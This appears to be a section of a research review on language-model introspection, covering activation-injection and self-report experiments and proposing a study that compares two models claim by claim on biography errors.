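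### Representing one's own processing

Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access doesn't establish introspection in the strong sense. Every layer of a language model uses hidden states, so a report that depends on them could come from ordinary processing. For example, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a hidden state became unusually large. This rule would often be right without representing the hidden state as a state of the model. They therefore also require the report to come from a representation of the model's own processing.

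Singh and colleagues show that some experiments do not demonstrate privileged access. In one by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B saw sentences with labels calculated from its hidden states, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the model's representation of the input words before any layer had processed them, and these classifiers did at least as well as the model. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

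In another experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict how strongly the models' own hidden states favoured a known fact over a contradictory claim in the prompt. For a prompt suggesting that the capital of France is Rome, the input-only classifier was given just "France" and "Rome". The classifier matched or beat the two large models tested. On one version of the task, it reached 57 percent accuracy, compared with 48 percent for Gemma-3-27B.

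In a different kind of experiment, the model can't infer the answer from the text. Lindsey (2025) altered Claude's hidden states by adding a pattern that represented a concept, then asked whether Claude noticed an injected thought. Claude reported some of these alterations and raised few false alarms. Singh and colleagues reproduced this with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, then added a third condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't alter its hidden states.

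Both models often reported these misleading prompts as injected thoughts. When they could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injected thought, while Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. The models may therefore have noticed something unusual without recognising an alteration of their hidden states. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models can't introspect, and they add that a model could pass this test without meeting their second condition.

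A study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) has been described as the most carefully controlled positive result. The researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices based on randomly selected preferences, such as how much a condo's ceiling height should matter, but never stated those preferences. The model's later descriptions of its preferences correlated at 0.54 with the ones that guided its choices, and at 0.74 after training on accurate self-reports. Because the preferences were random, the model couldn't have inferred them from common sense. But training may have stored facts about the preferences that the model could look up, so the result doesn't show that it monitored its decisions as it made them.

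Stronger evidence would show that a model uses a supposed self-monitoring state for several purposes, such as expressing doubt and deciding when to check an answer. It would also separate the state from its usual triggers. To separate guessing from rarity, for example, researchers could test the model on famous people it has to guess about and obscure people it knows well. A state that represents guessing should respond to the famous names rather than the obscure ones.

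Singh and colleagues acknowledge less demanding views of introspection. On one view, people learn about their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. On another, someone answers "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. On either view, a model could count as knowing its error if it reread claim 17, checked it against what it had learned and decided it was false. It would not need privileged access, because an equally knowledgeable outsider could do the same.

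### Locations that only the model can report

Nearly all of these experiments concern whole questions or internal states unrelated to errors. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) did test whether a model could report a location. OLMo 3 32B read nine short sentences while the researchers altered its hidden states at one of them, and it had to name that sentence. The text was the same whichever sentence they altered, so an outside reader could only guess and would be right 11.1 percent of the time. In the best setting, the model was right 89.6 percent of the time.

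In that setting, the researchers made the alteration at the first layer, and it was four times as large as a typical hidden state. When they made an alteration of the same relative strength at a later layer, accuracy fell to 37.7 percent. A probe could also identify the sentence with 37.2 percent accuracy in an untrained network. The network's design evidently carries traces of such a disturbance forward, and a model can learn to report them without any broader ability to inspect its processing. A wrong date in a biography may not leave a comparable trace, because the model writes it the same way as everything else.

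The evidence on real error locations is limited. The entity probes described earlier worked almost as well on other models' text as on their own model's text, and Gupta and Buscaldi's small comparison of hidden states did not separately analyze the claims on which the two models disagreed.

### Comparing models claim by claim

None of these studies has applied the disagreement test to claims within an answer. The following design is a proposal for doing so.

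Two models of similar ability, A and B, would each write biographies of the same people. Researchers would cut each of A's biographies just before every checkable detail, for example after "She was born in", and have B continue from there. If A wrote 1912 and B wrote 1921, the correct year, the claim would count as a disagreement. Independent fact-checkers would need to label both versions, since a labeller based on either model might share its mistakes.

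Both models would then read A's text up to the cut, and a probe on each model's hidden states would estimate how likely A was to get the next detail wrong. Both probes would be trained on the same labels, taken from all of A's claims, but tested only on disagreements. The researchers would repeat the procedure with B's biographies. If the models have privileged access to their own errors, A's probe should do better on A's text and B's on B's. If one model has more informative hidden states, its probe should do better on both.

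Hiding the detail matters because an outsider that knew the right year could otherwise catch the error without access to A. A second version that shows the detail would answer the more practical question of whether an editor should ask the writer or another model to check the biography.

Researchers would have to score each biography separately, which would require a lot of text. If the models agreed on 80 percent of claims, a 20-claim biography would contain about four disagreements. If A were wrong on two of them, pairing each wrong claim with each correct one would give four pairs to rank. Collecting 2,000 disagreements, about as many as Ashuach and colleagues had for some pairs of models on TriviaQA, would take around 500 biographies. Researchers would also need to match claims by type and repeat the scoring on a balanced set.

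Researchers could also test whether the writer, A, can report what its probe detects. They could ask A and B to rate the same claims in new conversations that don't reveal the author, and also ask A for ratings right after it writes each biography. If A did better than B only in its original conversation, the advantage might come from hidden states left over from writing, or from being told that the text was its own. Telling B that it wrote the same text would help separate these explanations.
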